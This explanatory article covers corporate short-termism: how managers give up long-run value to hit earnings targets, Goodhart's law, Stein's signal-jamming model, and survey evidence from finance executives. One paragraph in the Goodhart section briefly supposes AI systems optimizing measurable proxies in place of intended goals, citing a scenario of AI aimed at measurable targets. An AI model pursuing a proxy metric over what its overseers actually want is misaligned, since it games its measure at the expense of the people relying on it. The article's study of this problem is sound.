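# Corporate Short-Termism and Competitive Pressure to Optimize Measurable Targets

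## What is short-termism, and how does a number come to stand in for a firm's value?

Short-termism, which economists also call managerial myopia, is the choice of a smaller or earlier measured gain over an action that would be worth more to the firm in the long run. Critics usually accuse publicly traded companies of it, saying that their managers put off research, let equipment wear out or skimp on staff to make this quarter's profit look better. Economists disagree about how often this happens and how much harm it does, partly because people use the word for several different complaints.

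### Value and its stand-ins

The usual measure for judging whether a manager gave up something worth more is long-run value, which is the present value of all the profits a firm will earn, discounted at its cost of capital. Discounting makes money that arrives at different dates comparable. A dollar due later is worth less than a dollar now because a dollar now can earn a return. The cost of capital is the yearly return that the people who finance the firm could expect elsewhere at similar risk. If that rate is *r*, a profit of *P* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, and long-run value is the sum of these amounts over every future year. At 8 percent, $1 million due in ten years is worth about $463,000 today. A manager who turns down a distant profit because its present value is too small is not being short-sighted, provided she used the right rate.

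Nobody can observe a firm's long-run value, because most of the profits in the sum have not been earned yet. Investors and boards therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that value. For a listed company, the most closely watched proxy is earnings per share, the profit for a period divided by the number of shares. Analysts, many of them at banks and brokerages, publish forecasts of earnings per share. The average forecast usually serves as the earnings target, the figure people expect the firm to reach.

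In the United States, companies' results are compared with forecasts every three months. Companies file three quarterly reports a year, within 40 days for larger filers and 45 for the rest, and the annual report covers the fourth quarter (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*). In May 2026 the market regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed letting companies report every six months instead. In late November, when the change was still only a proposal, a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms.

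### Why spending on the future lowers profit today

Profit is revenue minus expenses, so a firm's profit in a given year depends on when accountants count its costs as expenses. When a firm buys a machine, accountants record it as an asset and deduct its cost from profit gradually over the years it is useful. Under a US rule that dates from the 1970s, a firm must instead deduct research and development costs from profit as it spends the money. FASB's *Recognition of Intangibles* (2024), a staff paper from the board that writes US accounting rules, attributes the rule to the future benefits being "at best uncertain" at the time of spending.

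Firms must also expense much of what they spend on making a workforce capable or customers loyal. The cost of building an intangible asset (something of value without physical substance) is an expense if the asset cannot be specifically identified, has an indeterminate life, or is inseparable from the continuing business as a whole. Good customer service fits the last description. A company that answers its phones promptly for five years may well earn more in the sixth, but its accounts for those five years record the wages as an expense and show no asset for the good service.

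Training raises a different problem because trained employees can leave, so the firm does not control the future benefit well enough to call it an asset. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Training Costs to Fulfil a Contract* (2020) applies this reasoning under the international accounting standards that many countries outside the United States use. A firm that trains its staff to work with one customer's equipment must expense the cost at once, even if it can bill that customer for the training.

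Under these rules, a drug company that buys a rival with a half-finished research project records the project as an asset, while a company that did identical work in its own laboratory records only expenses. Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangibles, firms also expense in-house research, but they record development as an asset once they can demonstrate that the project is technically feasible, will probably produce economic benefits, and meets several other conditions.

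There is still a case for the strict approach. If managers could book hopeful research as an asset, they could use it to flatter profit, and readers of the accounts would have to judge whether the hope was reasonable. Investors told FASB that they did not want much more software spending treated as an asset, because it would make companies harder to compare. No change is close. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported that FASB voted in May against taking up a project on research accounting for the time being, while Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) described the same session as a discussion of staff research that ended without decisions. The IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026) reported that the board decided in November to begin a targeted review of when intangibles count as assets.

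Some kinds of spending are also easier for outsiders to monitor than others. US firms must disclose their total research and development expense, so investors can at least see when it falls. Training and maintenance often have no line of their own. Roychowdhury (2006) points out in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* that they are included in general overhead. Investors can mistake a cut there for thrift.

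### Hitting a forecast

Suppose a firm has 50 million shares and is heading for a profit of $100 million for the year, or $2.00 a share. Analysts expect $2.05. To meet that forecast, the firm needs another $2.5 million in profit, or five cents a share.

One project in the research budget costs exactly that much, $2.5 million. It would bring in about $6.35 million in six years, which has a present value of $4 million at an 8 percent cost of capital. If the manager cancels it, then ignoring tax, profit rises by $2.5 million to $102.5 million and reported earnings rise by five cents to $2.05 a share. But the firm has given up something worth $4 million to save $2.5 million, so its owners are $1.5 million poorer, or three cents a share.

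Accounting rules influence which spending a manager cuts. If the manager had cancelled a $2.5 million machine with a useful life of five years, she would have raised this year's profit by only one year's share of the cost, $500,000, and earnings would have reached just $2.01. To hit the forecast that way, she would have had to cancel $12.5 million of machines. A dollar cut from research raises this year's profit five times as much as a dollar cut from these machines, even if the research is the better investment.

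Cancelling the project is real earnings management, which means changing what a firm does in order to raise reported profit. The manager could instead have reported the same $2.05 by changing only the books. Firms set aside a provision for customers who will not pay, and she could have trimmed it by $2.5 million without affecting whether any customer paid. Roychowdhury calls this accrual manipulation and gives the delayed write-off of assets as another example. It can mislead investors and may get the firm into trouble, but it does not by itself end a research project.

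Cutting research is the best-known form of real earnings management, but there are less obvious ones. A firm can offer steep discounts in the last weeks of the year, which pulls sales forward but teaches customers to wait for the next discount. A manufacturer can also raise its reported profit by making more than it expects to sell. Suppose a factory has $10 million of fixed costs and sells a million units. If it makes a million, each unit carries $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 1.25 million, each carries $8, so the cost of the million units sold drops by $2 million and reported profit rises by the same amount. The other $2 million of fixed cost is recorded as inventory, in 250,000 unsold units that the firm has paid to make and must now pay to store.

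Roychowdhury suggests two reasons why a manager would choose the method that does real damage. Auditors and regulators are more likely to question an accounting estimate than a decision about prices or production. Also, a manager who waits until the books close may find that the shortfall is bigger than any accounting adjustment she can get away with, when it is too late to cut research.

Not every research cut is short-termism. Some projects should be cancelled, and a discount can be good business. Roychowdhury's definition covers only departures from normal practice that managers make to hit a reporting goal. The example stated that the project was worth $4 million. An outsider looking at a real firm can see that it cut research and met its forecast, but not what the project was worth, which is why the size of the problem is so hard to establish.

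### Three claims that often run together

People who complain about short-termism may be making any of three claims:

- Investors discount the future too heavily.
- Managers care too much about the present share price.
- Managers favor what they can measure over what they cannot, whatever its date.

The research project shows how the claims differ. Suppose investors discount at 17 percent when the proper rate is 8. To them, $6.35 million in six years is worth slightly less than $2.5 million today, so the project looks like a waste of money. A manager who cancels it is giving her shareholders what they want. A full explanation of the project would not change their minds, because the fault lies in how heavily they discount future returns.

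Now let investors discount at 8 percent, as they should. They would be glad to pay for the project if they knew what it was worth, but they see only earnings of $2.00 against a forecast of $2.05. A manager who plans to sell shares next month, or who fears for her job if the price drops, may cancel the project even though everyone's discount rate is correct. (Whether she gains anything by it when investors expect such cuts is a puzzle that economists have built formal models to solve.)

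The claim about measurement also applies to organizations without impatient investors or a share price, such as English public hospitals and ambulance services. In the early 2000s, every country of the United Kingdom set its ambulance services the same target of reaching 75 percent of the most urgent emergency calls within 8 minutes, though not all by the same date. Only England tied the target to a public ranking, which gave each service zero to three stars every year. Chief executives of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that only England met the target and that the other countries missed it by wide margins. The pressure plainly raised England's reported number. Faster ambulances probably account for some of the increase, but Bevan and Hamblin also examined evidence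 of gaming in the English figures.

Hospital emergency departments, which worked to a four-hour limit on waiting times, show more clearly what a target can leave out. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* summarizes research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who found that managers kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission, and turned trolleys into "beds" by placing them in hallways. In *Austerity measures and the transforming role of A&E professionals*, most of the emergency staff who took part felt that countable targets had become the main objective, at odds with care and empathy. These perceptions do not show how much care suffered. The ambulance queues shifted waiting into time that the target did not count. Patients bore that wait immediately, so managers were not trading a future benefit for a present one.

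A hospital chief who planned to stay for twenty years would have faced the same target every year, so a short horizon doesn't fully explain what the managers did, even if worrying about their own jobs is a short horizon of a kind. The bias toward what can be measured can even favor the distant future. A patient family firm might invest in a warehouse with well-documented savings over two decades but refuse to spend the money on treating customers better this year, because nobody can put a figure on what better treatment is worth.

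The remedy depends on which claim is true. Making managers hold their shares for longer might protect the research project from a manager who watches the share price. It would do little about investors who really discount at 17 percent, and it would not help the patient in the ambulance.

### Goodhart's law

The general form of the measurement problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for a measure of the money supply that moved reliably with national income, and used it as a target to try to control inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.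 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), restated the idea in the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law applies to a firm roughly as follows. Earnings are a fair guide to value as long as managers concentrate on running the business, because sound businesses tend to earn more. Once a manager's pay or job depends on earnings, she has reason to find ways to raise earnings without raising value, and earnings become a less reliable guide. Goodhart also observes, though people often leave this out, that whoever set the target wants to announce a success and may overlook manipulated figures. A board that chose the earnings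 target and has to defend that choice to shareholders is in much the same position.

Strathern's wording is stronger than the evidence requires. Earnings do not become worthless when analysts start to forecast them, and Goodhart himself spoke only of a tendency. The harm depends on how hard people push a metric and how costly it is to manipulate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which a useful metric stops helping, or does damage, when people push it too far. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes the role of manipulation costs in formulas that make predictions from indicators people can distort. If the cost of distorting an indicator rises with the square of the distortion, doubling the weight on every indicator quadruples the resulting error, because people distort twice as much and the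 formula counts each unit of distortion twice as heavily.

Thomas (2019) observes in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that most current AI methods work by optimizing metrics. People who study AI risk look to firms as an older case of the same problem, and they ask whether markets correct firms that pursue proxies. If markets do not, competition may also favor firms that give AI systems the same kind of target, as in AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of AI aimed at measurable goals.

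## Why would managers sacrifice value if investors are not fooled?

In 1986 the financial economist Michael Jensen argued that managers who care about their company's share price have no reason to be short-sighted. In an efficient market, where prices reflect the information investors have, investors understand that cutting a good project now means less profit later. The share price therefore falls, and the manager who made the cut is worse off. Jensen accepted that some managers are short-sighted, but he thought this was because they owned little stock and earned bonuses on accounting profit, or because they misunderstood what drives share prices. On this view, the solution is to make managers care more about the share price.

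Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, answered Jensen with a model in which that cure makes things worse. Investors in the model are rational and aren't fooled, but managers still waste money to raise current earnings. The more managers care about today's share price, the more they waste.

### Borrowing from next year

In Stein's model, a firm's natural earnings in year *t* are what it would earn if its manager did nothing to inflate earnings. They are the sum of a permanent part, *z*ₜ, and a transitory part, *v*ₜ. A shock to the permanent part, such as winning a loyal group of customers, carries over into every later year, while a shock to the transitory part, such as a warm winter, affects only that year's earnings. Neither the manager nor investors can observe the two parts separately.

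The manager can add an amount *b* to this year's earnings by taking it from next year's. She sells an asset too early, or skips an investment, and next year's earnings are lower by *c*(*b*). Observed earnings in year *t* are therefore

*e*ₜ = *z*ₜ + *v*ₜ + *b*ₜ − *c*(*b*ₜ₋₁)

The first dollar she borrows costs 1 + *r* next year, where *r* is the cost of capital, because she gives up her least valuable project first. Each further dollar costs more because she gives up better projects. Any borrowing lowers the firm's long-run value. Investors cannot see *b*.

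Investors price the shares by forecasting future earnings from past ones. They put a weight *α*₀ on the current year, which depends on *k*, the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the transitory ones:

*α*₀ = √(*k*²/4 + *k*) − *k*/2

*k* and *α*₀ are close to zero when earnings are mostly noise, and *α*₀ is closer to one when shocks tend to last. An extra dollar of earnings today raises the forecast for every future year by *α*₀, so the share price rises by *α*₀/*r*, the value of receiving *α*₀ a year forever.

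The manager owns shares. She collects this year's earnings as a dividend, sells a fraction *π* of her shares at the current price and keeps the rest. If she borrows one more dollar per share, she gains the dollar itself and another *πα*₀/*r* from the higher sale price. Next year she bears the cost on the shares she kept, which is worth (1 − *π*)*c*′(*b*)/(1 + *r*) today. Here *c*′(*b*) is the amount by which the last dollar of borrowing reduces next year's earnings. She stops when the gain equals the cost:

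*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*)] × [1 + *πα*₀/*r*]

If *π* is zero, *c*′(*b*) equals 1 + *r* and she borrows nothing.

Suppose the cost of capital is 10 percent, the manager sells 5 percent of her shares, and *k* is 0.5, which makes *α*₀ equal to 0.5. An extra dollar of earnings per share leads investors to expect 50 cents more every year, so the price rises by $5. For each share she started with, she gains a dollar in dividends and 25 cents from selling at the higher price. She keeps borrowing until the last dollar borrowed costs about $1.45 next year, since 0.95 × 1.45 / 1.10 is roughly 1.25. Her hurdle rate, the lowest return at which she will approve a hidden investment, is about 45 percent instead of 10 percent.

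The 45 percent hurdle rate is an illustration, not an estimate. The rate would be 17 percent if she sold 1 percent of her shares and 83 percent if she sold 10 percent. It also assumes that the cost comes after exactly one year. The formula raises the payoff she requires by about 32 percent. If the cost came after six years and she sold shares only this once, the same increase would raise the hurdle rate from 10 percent a year to only about 15 percent.

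### Why she cannot stop

Investors know *r*, *π*, *α*₀ and the cost curve, so they can solve the manager's problem for the amount she borrows. Suppose she borrows $10 million a year, and the cost of each extra dollar rises linearly from $1.10 to $1.45. Borrowing $10 million then takes about $12.7 million out of the following year's earnings. After the first year, reported earnings include a new $10 million but subtract $12.7 million for the previous year's borrowing, so they are about $2.7 million lower than if she had never started. Investors add the $2.7 million back and estimate natural earnings correctly. The share price is correct, but lower than if the manager left earnings alone.

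Now suppose she stops borrowing and lets reported earnings drop by $10 million. Investors cannot see that she has stopped and still assume she borrowed, so they conclude that the business itself earned $10 million less. They treat half of the drop as permanent and cut their valuation of the firm by $50 million. If she owns 1 percent of the company, stopping costs her $100,000 in dividends and $25,000 on the shares she sells. The better earnings next year are worth about $110,000 to her today, which leaves her $15,000 worse off than if she had kept borrowing.

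Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if the manager never borrowed from future earnings and investors never expected her to, but if investors stopped expecting it, she would gain by starting. Economists call this signal-jamming, which means taking hidden action to inflate a signal that others use to judge value or ability, even when they expect the inflation. Jensen was right that managers cannot systematically fool investors, but managers may still try.

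### Which firms and which spending

The model concerns investment that outsiders cannot see. They can identify the money a firm puts into a new factory, so a manager gains little by cancelling one. Spending on client service is easier to cut unnoticed because it is mixed in with other operating costs. Prices can hide investment too. When customers find it hard to switch suppliers, a firm can invest in future sales by charging less now, and a myopic manager charges too much. Stein points out that this is awkward for researchers, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the spending that accounts record best.

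Investors' patience with start-ups is weak evidence about the pressure on mature firms. Jensen cited biotechnology start-ups such as Genentech, which had high share prices while they lost money, as evidence that stock market investors accept long horizons. But a start-up's value may depend on a product that does not exist yet, in which case its current earnings are a poor guide to its future and *α*₀ is small. Lowering *α*₀ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the hurdle rate in the example from 45 percent to 22 percent.

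Jensen also relied on a 1985 finding by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella that share prices outside the oil industry tend to rise when companies announce more investment. He inferred that the market is not myopic, and that managers who want a high share price therefore have no reason to hold investment back. Stein's model is consistent with the first inference but not the second. In the model, the more a manager underinvests, the better the news when she does invest. If investors know that she approves only projects that return at least 45 percent, they will be more pleased to hear that she has found one than if her minimum were 10 percent.

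Stein's own example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance young technology firms. Analog carried these stakes at cost, so the firms' losses did not reduce its reported profit. In 1985 a change in accounting standards required Analog to include those losses, and over the next three years the resulting expenses averaged 18 percent of profits. Its new investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while research in its own laboratories kept growing. The timing fits the model, but Analog reported the venture losses on a separate line, so investors should have been able to allow for them. This is also a single company, which may have had other reasons to cut back.

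### Reputation instead of shares

Worrying about her career can lead a manager who owns no shares into the same trap. Stein adapted his method from Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which dates from 1982. In Holmstrom's model, a manager's output each year is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Nobody, including the manager, knows her talent at the outset. Employers observe her output but not her effort, and they pay her in advance what they expect her to produce. She therefore has a reason to work harder, to look more talented and raise her future pay. Holmstrom compares her position to a rat race. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't make her look more talented than she is, but if she worked less they would think her less able.

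What she does in this race is useful, though, because hidden effort adds to output, whereas hidden borrowing in Stein's model destroys value. Suppose talent drifts over time, employers put half the weight on her latest output when they judge it, and she discounts the future at 10 percent. She will then work until the last dollar of output costs her 83 cents' worth of effort. The efficient level is a full dollar, and she would reach it if she did not discount at all. If her talent never changed, employers would eventually learn it and she would have no reason to work. Young managers, whose ability is most uncertain, may work too hard. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of Holmstrom's paper and found that the results remained qualitatively the same.)

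Holmstrom also considers how managers' careers affect investment. An investment tests the judgment of the manager who proposed it. A cautious manager would rather avoid the test, because on average it leaves her reputation unchanged and only adds risk. Since she alone knows which projects are available, she can claim that she found nothing worth doing. In another example, the manager knows something about a project's chance of success that she cannot prove to her employer, and she invests in nothing even if she is indifferent to risk. These managers turn down good risks whether the payoff would come soon or much later, so Holmstrom's result is about caution more than short horizons.

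*Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results* (Narayanan, 1985) models a manager who has private information about her own decisions. She chooses projects that bring in profit quickly, hoping to improve her reputation sooner and so raise her wages, even when a slower project would be better for shareholders. The temptation is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms. The effects of experience and risk fit with how people learn about ability, since one good year changes opinions of a novice more than of a veteran and is weaker evidence of skill in a business where results vary widely.

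### Takeovers, and spending that investors can see

In Stein's 1989 model, *π* can also stand for the chance that a takeover forces the manager to give up her shares at the market price. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein 1988) examines takeovers on their own. If shareholders are poorly informed, a temporary fall in earnings can leave a firm undervalued, and a raider may then buy it for less than it is worth. A manager who knows the firm is sound may boost current profit to prevent that. She starts out better informed than shareholders, and her costly action conveys some of what she knows, as an investment cut sometimes does, whereas signal-jamming conveys nothing. Stein notes that the severity of the problem depends on shareholders' beliefs, how much inside information raiders have, and how badly managers want to keep control.

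Pressure from the share price can also push managers to invest too much. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment*, keep the manager's concern for the current price and vary what investors can see. If investors cannot observe how much the firm invests in long-run projects, it invests too little, as in Stein's model. If they can observe the amount but not how productive it is, Bebchuk and Stole find that the firm invests too much, because a large budget can make investors think the manager has good projects.

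US firms must disclose their total research spending, but an investor who sees a bigger budget cannot tell whether the added projects are any good. Research spending is therefore closer to the case where firms overinvest. Staff training is closer to Stein's case because it is harder to find in the accounts.

### More reports and more precise ones

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2014) examines whether the frequency of reporting can lead managers to sacrifice value. In its model, a manager chooses between a long-term project and a short-term one that is worth less but brings in more cash in the first period. She can also decline to invest, which is the right choice if business conditions are bad, and she has private information about how likely bad conditions are. She acts entirely in the interest of current shareholders,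 some of whom will sell after the first period.

If investors know everything the manager knows, she never picks the short-term project, however many shareholders plan to sell early. The price after the first period already includes the cash the long-term project will bring in later. Jensen's argument is therefore correct when investors are fully informed.

Now suppose investors can see that the firm has invested, but not which project it chose. If the firm reports only after the second period, the manager cannot influence the earlier share price by producing quick cash, so she chooses the long-term project. If it reports after each period and shareholders are impatient enough, she chooses the short-term one.

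Frequent reports also do some good. In this model, a manager whose information is somewhat unfavorable may invest anyway, because investors will value her project at the average for all projects that managers undertake. An early report makes that less attractive. Without any reports, nobody invests, because a price that rewarded investment would draw in managers with bad projects as well as good ones, and the average project loses money. Gigler and colleagues conclude that frequent reporting is better when shareholders are patient, and that when they are not, whether it is better depends on how much bad investment it prevents. A laboratory experiment, *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, found that frequent reports made participants modestly more short-termist and did not reduce overinvestment.

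Greater precision in earnings reports can do similar harm. *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) distinguishes hard information, such as earnings, which a firm can verify, from soft information, such as the skill of its staff, which it cannot. In the paper's model, a firm is equally likely to be good or bad. Bad firms always have low earnings. A good firm that puts a fraction *λ* of its new capital into intangible investment has low earnings with probability *λ*². If investors expect good firms to put half their new capital into intangibles, a clear report of low earnings reduces the chance that the firm is good from 50 percent to 20 percent. Investors are right to make this inference, but the manager of a good firm can foresee the resulting price drop, so she has a reason to invest less in intangibles.

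The manager would invest the right amount if the firm could disclose its long-run value directly, or if it disclosed nothing. She invests too little when it discloses only the information that can be verified. But vague reports make raising money more expensive, because investors who may need to sell their shares worry about trading against someone better informed and ask for a larger stake. Edmans and colleagues find that firms with middling investment opportunities should report least precisely. Firms with poor opportunities have little investment to protect, and firms with excellent ones will invest even if they report precisely.

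A manager may be unable to keep a promise to keep earnings reports vague. When earnings are good, she will want to publish them, so investors will treat an uninformative report as a sign of bad earnings. Edmans and colleagues therefore suggest that a legal cap on disclosure could help, although the usual argument is that regulators should require more disclosure.

### How well the assumptions hold

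Stein assumes that managers care about the current price without explaining why they must. He mentions a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, in which US executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The survey supports the assumption for American firms but does not show whether the concern did any damage. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, observe that short-termism in these theories depends on the horizon of a manager's incentives, not their size. However many shares a manager owned, if she had to keep them all for decades and no takeover could force her to sell, *π* would be zero and so would her borrowing.

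Investors also know more about the manager in Stein's model than they could in reality. They know how much she cares about the share price, so they can work out exactly how much she borrows from future earnings. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6*, sets out a model by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia in which investors are unsure how much the manager cares about the price. They correct for inflated earnings accurately on average, but they get individual firms wrong. Because they know this makes earnings less reliable, they put less weight on them, which weakens managers' incentive to inflate earnings but doesn't remove it.

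The most serious objection is that shareholders could fix the problem with a contract that pays the manager only for long-run results. Investors who knew about the contract would pay more for the shares. Gigler and colleagues reply that once the contract had convinced buyers, the current shareholders would want to change it so that the manager produced attractive early figures before they sold. Buyers would foresee this and ignore the contract. In their model, the current shareholders have the short horizon, and the manager only does what they want.

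That reply is weaker if shareholders cannot easily rewrite a contract, or if they intend to keep their shares. *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* (Narayanan, 1996) finds that managers underinvest in the long term when their pay is all cash and overinvest when it is all stock, but that a mix of cash and restricted stock can lead them to invest efficiently. Stein's result therefore depends on something preventing firms from writing such contracts or making them too costly.

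Shareholders may also want short projects for good reason. In *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (Thakor, 2020), managers prefer long-horizon projects because these let them extract more from the firm for themselves. For some firms, a shorter project is worth more to the owners once they account for what the manager would have taken from a longer one, so choosing it is not myopic.

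### Does an efficient market lead firms to plan well?

*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, appears to support Jensen. It proves that if markets are efficient, firms plan consistently over time and invest the right amount, and that this result fails under almost any departure from efficiency, however slight. Yet the firms in Stein's model invest badly even though their market is efficient.

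The two models differ in what buyers can see. Hellwig's model has no manager separate from the owners. A first group of owners decides how much to invest, then either shuts the firm down or sells it to a second group, which hires workers and collects the profit. Buyers can see how much capital the firm has, and in an efficient market they pay what they should expect it to earn. If the first owners invest too little, they get a lower price and bear the loss themselves. In Stein's model, buyers cannot see how much the manager borrows, so the share price reflects the amount they expect. If she borrows more than that, the shares are overpriced until the next earnings arrive, and she can sell some before then.

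Hellwig produces short-termism by making prices wrong. In his main example, share prices overreact to news because random buying by some funds mixes with informed trading. Owners may invest too much in the hope of selling at an inflated price, and they shut down sound firms when the market is too gloomy. Across the economy the outcome is too little investment, because the waste reduces total profits and share prices fall with them. Stein had listed mispriced shares as a source of myopia distinct from hidden actions, so the two accounts are compatible. (Hellwig groups Stein's paper with work that blames psychological or belief biases, but everyone in Stein's model is rational.)

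The two accounts call for different remedies. In Stein's model, the manager would have no reason to borrow if investors could see her doing it. In Hellwig's model, buyers can already see investment, so disclosing more about it would not help. A long-term contract that ties the manager to the first owners' wishes would save some sound firms from closure. But it could make matters worse when the market is too optimistic, because those owners want her to raise the price at which they sell by hiring more workers than the firm can profitably use.

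## Do managers give up long-run value to hit earnings targets?

Stein's model shows only that managers could waste money to raise current earnings even when investors expect them to. The best-known evidence that they do is a late 2003 survey of finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) report in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They emailed 3,174 members of a professional organization and left paper questionnaires at a conference in New York. About one in ten of the people they approached replied, representing 401 firms. The main results cover the 312 firms they could identify as public companies. They also interviewed 20 executives.

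### What finance executives said they would do

One question asked what a company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of those who answered, 79.9 percent agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3 percent agreed that it might delay a new project even at "a small sacrifice in value". Only 7.9 percent thought it might alter accounting assumptions. The 55.3 percent is stronger evidence that managers give up long-run value, because the item about discretionary spending does not mention any loss. An executive could agree to that item while thinking only of wasteful advertising.

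Roychowdhury argues that auditors question estimates more readily than business decisions, which could explain why executives said they preferred cutting spending to adjusting the books. One interviewed executive gave the same reason. But the survey came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the books.

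A second question described a company with a 12 percent cost of capital that finds a project returning 16 percent at the same risk. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would lower current earnings by ten cents a share. Executives gave the probability that their company would take the project at each of four levels of earnings.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead |
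|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% |

The project is equally good in every row, yet the average probability of going ahead drops by 21 points when doing so would make the company miss a target it would otherwise hit. (The 59 percent is an average of stated probabilities, although the paper at one point describes it as the share of executives who would accept the project.) In Stein's model every cent of earnings counts equally, so something about the target itself must matter too. Graham and colleagues suggest that investors assume most firms can "find the money" for another cent or two of earnings, and so take a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. This is similar to the trap in Stein's model, where a manager who stops inflating earnings appears to run a worse business.

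In the last row, the firm is heading for $1.40 and will miss its target badly whether or not it invests, so a manager who cared only about the target should be as willing to invest as in the first row. The researchers were surprised that more executives didn't accept the project in this case. Perhaps managers also dislike making a bad quarter worse.

The survey's famous 78 percent figure comes from a third question, which asked how much value the executive's firm would sacrifice to avoid "a bumpy earnings path". The answers were none (22 percent), small (52 percent), moderate (24 percent) and large (2 percent). The 78 percent is the sum of the last three, and two-thirds of that group chose "small". Among technology firms, which tend to have more research to cut, only 7.7 percent answered "none".

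The question behind the 78 percent figure asked what firms would do to keep earnings smooth. It didn't ask about earnings targets or about what firms had already done. Later papers often blur these distinctions. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) reports that 78 percent of executives would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets, and *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) reports that 78 percent would forgo a profitable project to avoid missing a target. Even the original abstract is slightly inaccurate, since it describes executives as admitting to "sacrificing" value, which suggests they had already done so.

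A survey can show what executives believe and which reasons they find respectable, but not whether they act accordingly, and nine in ten of the people approached for this one did not reply. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, because managers have little reason to admit to destroying value. Their own interviews make this explanation less convincing. Fifteen of the 20 executives interviewed thought that every company would or should take such steps, provided it stayed within the rules and the sacrifice was not too large, and people do not usually hide what they consider sensible.

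We also can't tell from the answers how much value firms lose. If the 16 percent project paid off after one year, turning it down would cost about $3.57 for every $100 not invested. If it paid off after five years, the cost would be about $19. In a follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) claimed that companies trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than investors lost in the recent high-profile frauds, but answers such as "small" and "moderate" are too imprecise to support that comparison.

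### Firms that just reach the forecast

Earnings cluster at or just above analysts' forecasts, as we would expect if managers behave as they told the researchers they would. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, examined about 2,200 US public companies outside finance between 1990 and 2019. Earnings matched the forecast or beat it by no more than 0.05 percent of the firm's assets in about 6 percent of yearly results, and fell short by no more than that in fewer than 2 percent.

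Comparing firms just above and just below an earnings forecast is not a reliable natural experiment, because managers work to land on one side. That effort is what makes the comparison interesting, but it also means the two groups may already differ in other ways. The method works when people cannot control which side of a line they land on, as is often assumed of students who narrowly pass or fail an exam. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so any later difference between them must come from crossing the line.

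Managers can hit an earnings target by cutting research, but also by trimming a provision or talking the forecast down. Four in five of the executives in the 2003 survey said their firms gave analysts some guidance, and most of those interviewed steered analysts toward a number below the firm's internal target. Some firms also land just above the forecast because their business is steady and easy to predict. *Analyst Information Precision and Small Earnings Surprises* (Veenman and Bissessur, 2016) found that analysts' forecasts differed from one another about 50 percent more before a small miss than before a small beat, so the two groups of firms already differed before they reported earnings.

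*Making Sense of Cents* (Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues, 2009) compared firms that just beat forecasts with low-quality earnings, raised by spending cuts and accruals, to firms that just missed forecasts with high-quality earnings. Shares in the first group did better in the short term, but the advantage reversed over three years. Firms that had cut discretionary spending to beat the forecast also issued more shares in the following year, and their insiders sold more, which is consistent with expecting the price to fall.

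The reversal is evidence against Stein's assumption that investors correctly allow for inflated earnings, because if they had, the shares would not have started out too high. But Tong and Zhang object to how the paper classifies firms as low-quality. A firm could qualify if its research or advertising spending grew by less than that year's median, so when the median increase was 10 percent, a firm that raised research spending by 8 percent would count as having cut it.

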